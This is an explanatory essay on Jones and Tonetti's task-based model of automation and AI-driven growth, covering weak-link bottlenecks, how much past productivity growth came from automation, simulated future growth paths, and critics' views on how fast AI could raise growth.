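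Suppose a restaurant's output depends equally on cooking and serving, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. If the kitchen becomes ten times as productive and nothing else changes, output rises by 82 percent. If the kitchen becomes infinitely productive, output only doubles, because the waiters can't keep up. Jones and Tonetti call a task that limits output in this way a "weak link".

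They apply the same reasoning to AI by asking what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive overnight. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, then GDP is multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. Infinitely productive software would therefore raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by 0.9 percent if σ is 0.3, the value in the March draft. Jones and Tonetti also consider all work that someone could do remotely with a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by half if σ is 0.5, and by slightly less than a fifth if σ is 0.3.

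These figures are small partly because the formula leaves everyone else's output unchanged, as if the displaced workers did nothing afterwards. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already there, the gain from automating all cognitive work would be almost 50 percent at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti present the calculation as a warm-up, but their full model lets workers move.

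Weak links affect output more when productivity falls than when it rises. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cited two figures from Jones and Tonetti's working paper the day after the NBER issued it. Output rises by less than 1 percent if tasks worth 1 percent of GDP become ten times as productive, but falls by 68 percent on impact if those tasks become a tenth as productive.

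The production function gives the second number if people and machines stay where they are, but only with a lower σ than in the March draft. The loss is 68 percent at σ = 0.2 and 39 percent at σ = 0.3. A July 2026 blog post, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth*, also gives 0.2 as the paper's value, so Jones and Tonetti probably lowered σ after March. At σ = 0.2, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only 0.5 percent.

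The 68 percent loss is the loss on impact, before workers and machines can move to the failing task. If they could move freely, the loss at σ = 0.2 would be about 6 percent. Neely's example is the failure of Delta's automated system for calculating aircraft weight and balance, which delayed more than 1,000 flights while crews used manual workarounds. It illustrates why a firm might want to keep people who can still do an automated task by hand, but it isn't evidence for a loss as large as 68 percent.

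Jones (2026) drew a related conclusion about safety in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slides for a talk he gave alone in May. He argued that weak links delay the large benefits of AI, but that its harms can come quickly.

### How much past growth came from automation

A firm automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a person. Suppose a worker costs $40 an hour and processes 20 invoices, or $2 each, while a machine costs $100 an hour and processes 40, or $2.50 each. The firm keeps the worker until the machine can process 50 invoices an hour, when both cost $2 per invoice. The firm saves nothing when it first switches, but it gains later because the machine keeps getting faster and the worker would not have.

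If automation means only the switch, then, it contributes nothing to growth, and Jones and Tonetti give zero as one answer to their own question. Their main accounting also includes what happens after the switch:

TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income × gap)

The baseline is growth from people getting better at their tasks and from changes in Z. The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

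In American private business, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital received 35 percent of income. The March draft puts the gap between machines' rate of improvement and the baseline rate at 3.6 percentage points or more, and the baseline at −0.1 percent or less. At those values, machines' faster improvement accounts for all of the TFP growth. In the five industries that Jones and Tonetti studied separately, the gap ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers. The January draft put the gap at 5 points or more in all five.

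People have barely improved at their work since 1950, apart from the effect of more schooling, which the official statistics already remove. As an example, Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate today would probably be only slightly better than one in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. TFP growth in private business would have been 87 percent lower. Machines would have done their old tasks so cheaply that capital's share of income in 2023 would have been almost zero instead of 42 percent, and their rapid improvement would have applied to only a tiny share of spending.

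The industry figures are lower, in large part because they assume that automation stopped later, in 1987, which leaves less time for losses to build up. Stopping it then would have eliminated at least half of later TFP growth in motor vehicles, retail and software, and 20 percent in computers. A percentage for automation's contribution is hard to interpret without a date and a definition. The January draft concluded that stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth, but the Markus' Academy summary of the February seminar put automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

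The calculation also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast if nobody could use them for new tasks. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would presumably have shifted. They use the calculation to account for past growth, not to predict what a ban on automation would have done.

### Testing the premises

Official statistics don't record what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle perform. They asked it how far firms had automated each task at different dates, and averaged the answers. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The automation rate, the share of remaining human tasks that passes to machines in a year, averaged 1.7 percent.

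The rest of the accounting depends on this rate. When machines take over a task, its workers can move to the remaining tasks. Having more people on each of those tasks raises output per worker, even if nobody gets better at any task. Jones and Tonetti estimate this effect as the automation rate divided by (1 − σ), or about 2.4 points a year at σ = 0.3. Subtracting it from the 2.3 percent annual growth in their measure of labor productivity leaves the baseline of −0.1 percent.

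If the true automation rate were half as high, they would subtract only 1.2 points. The baseline would rise to 1.1 percent and the gap in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, so machines would hardly have improved faster than people. The gap would also fall below 3 points in every other sector, and would be negative in software.

In January, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the queries many times to estimate the margin of error. That would show how much the answers vary, but it wouldn't reveal whether ChatGPT consistently overstates automation. Checking a sample of tasks against historical records would be a better test.

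The accounting also assumes that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labor, on average, as the other tasks people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution refined human vision and movement over millions of years, but not the ability to solve complex math problems. People solve such problems slowly, so they take a lot of labor, and firms automate them early.

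This is plausible for calculation, but firms may also automate some tasks early because those tasks are small and routine. If newly automated tasks used only half as much labor as the average remaining task, this would affect the results in the same way as halving the automation rate. The large gap in private business therefore depends on two uncertain premises, and a moderate error in either could eliminate most of it.

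The evidence on σ is better. Economists have often estimated how easily capital as a whole replaces labor as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 review by Gechert and colleagues that argues for an average of 0.3, and two other recent studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These are upper limits for σ, because they also reflect firms' ability to move tasks from people to machines. The share of income paid to computers is further evidence. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, despite an enormous increase in computing power. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

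The historical results are also less sensitive to σ than to the automation rate. With σ at 0.1, the gap in private business is 2.2 points, and stopping automation in 1950 removes at least 57 percent of TFP growth. With σ at 0.5, the gap is 6.2 points and the loss is 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen.

### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on finding new ideas, which make machines much better and people slightly better at their tasks. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to spend on research. Each new idea is harder to find than the last, which weakens this feedback.

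The first scenario continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the March draft, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent in 2020 to only 2.5 percent by 2075. The second scenario assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. The simulation begins in 2020 at twice the historical growth rate, so 2030, for example, is best read as ten years after such a change begins.

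The table compares the versions. Extra income is measured against a path of constant growth.

| Result | Jones and Tonetti, January | Jones and Tonetti, March | Jones, May slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patterns: extra income by 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Past patterns: extra income by 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| All machines like computers: growth in 2030 | – | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| All machines like computers: growth in 2040 | – | 9.6% | 13.0% |

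The long-run outcome depends on the last few tasks. If people must always do 3 percent of all tasks, growth ultimately falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, and labor's share of income rises toward 100 percent. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital. In the intermediate case, the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and capital's share settles at a little over a third. If past patterns continue, the three paths look almost the same for 75 years, so several decades of ordinary growth would not show which path the economy was on.

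For the middle case, Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the feedback in a number, Φ (phi). If total output rises by 1 percent, the resulting research and automation eventually raise output per person by Φ percent. When Φ is below one, long-run growth in income per person is:

g = Φ × n/(1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth, which they set at 1 percent a year. If past patterns continue, Φ is 0.95. One percent more people then leads to 0.95 percent more output per person. That extra output funds research that adds 0.95 times as much again, and so on. The rounds add up to growth of 19 percent a year, although the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. When Φ is above one, each round is larger than the one before and growth explodes. In the computer scenario, Φ is 2.06.

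The first scenario is therefore very close to the dividing line. The March draft also gives an approximate formula for Φ based on the data:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + x/(1 − σ))/3

Here x is the automation rate in percent, 0.5 is the assumed annual improvement in people, and 3 is the initial growth of total output. With x at 1.7, raising σ from 0.30 to 0.32 brings Φ to one. Halving x instead would reduce long-run growth from 19 percent to between 1 and 3 percent, depending on how much of the higher baseline comes from people improving.

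The long-run predictions are therefore too sensitive to be relied on much, but the prediction of a slow start is more robust. Even at σ = 0.5, a rough calculation with the draft's equations puts the explosion more than 150 years away if automation continues at its past rate.

### The dispute over speed

Critics mostly object to that last condition. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario in the version the post discusses. Bayesian Investor also predicts that around 2030 robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. After that, σ would matter much less, because the remaining weak links would mostly be things like energy supply instead of human labor.

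The disagreement is therefore mainly about when machines will be able to do everything, since Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once they can. Bayesian Investor points out that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that learns many kinds of task. This is a fair objection to extrapolating from earlier automation such as combine harvesters and spreadsheets. The post also cites the evaluator METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. In November 2026, METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

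But METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and the post's claim that the same pattern will hold for physical work is a prediction. At 30 percent growth, the economy doubles in less than three years, so the supply of most things people buy would have to grow almost that fast. The post also leaves out work such as dementia care because it isn't needed for "expanding Elon Musk's empire". GDP includes such care, though, so slow progress there will hold down measured growth if people spend a rising share of their income on it.

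Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the historical exercise as very reasonable but argues that the model of the future leaves out much of what is new about AI:

- A new idea in the model improves machines by the same proportion at every task, whereas real firms would direct research at the weak links.
- The model doesn't distinguish AI research from other research, so it can't represent AI that speeds up its own development.
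- AI may make research itself more productive, but the model holds the relationship between research spending and new ideas fixed.
- Companies could create digital workers much faster than the human workforce grows.

The point about directing research seems the most damaging of these. As machines make other tasks cheap, the weak links take a growing share of spending, so the reward for automating them rises. Digital workers change less than they might appear to, because machines in the model can already fully replace people within a task. They would speed up growth mainly if they could do tasks that other machines can't, or if companies could build them much more cheaply.

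Weak links do not necessarily rule out a growth explosion. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which an explosion is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) agree with technologists that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but think economic growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 or 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline and note that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

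Their baseline is about twice the growth rate in Jones and Tonetti's first scenario and roughly half the 2040 rate in the second. For the next 15 years, it is easier to defend than 30 percent because it allows for a sharp change from the past without requiring robots to take over most physical work almost as soon as they can do it.

Jones and Tonetti regard their two scenarios as extremes and expect the transition to involve a mix of both. Writing alone, Jones thinks that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, but he expects that change to take decades.
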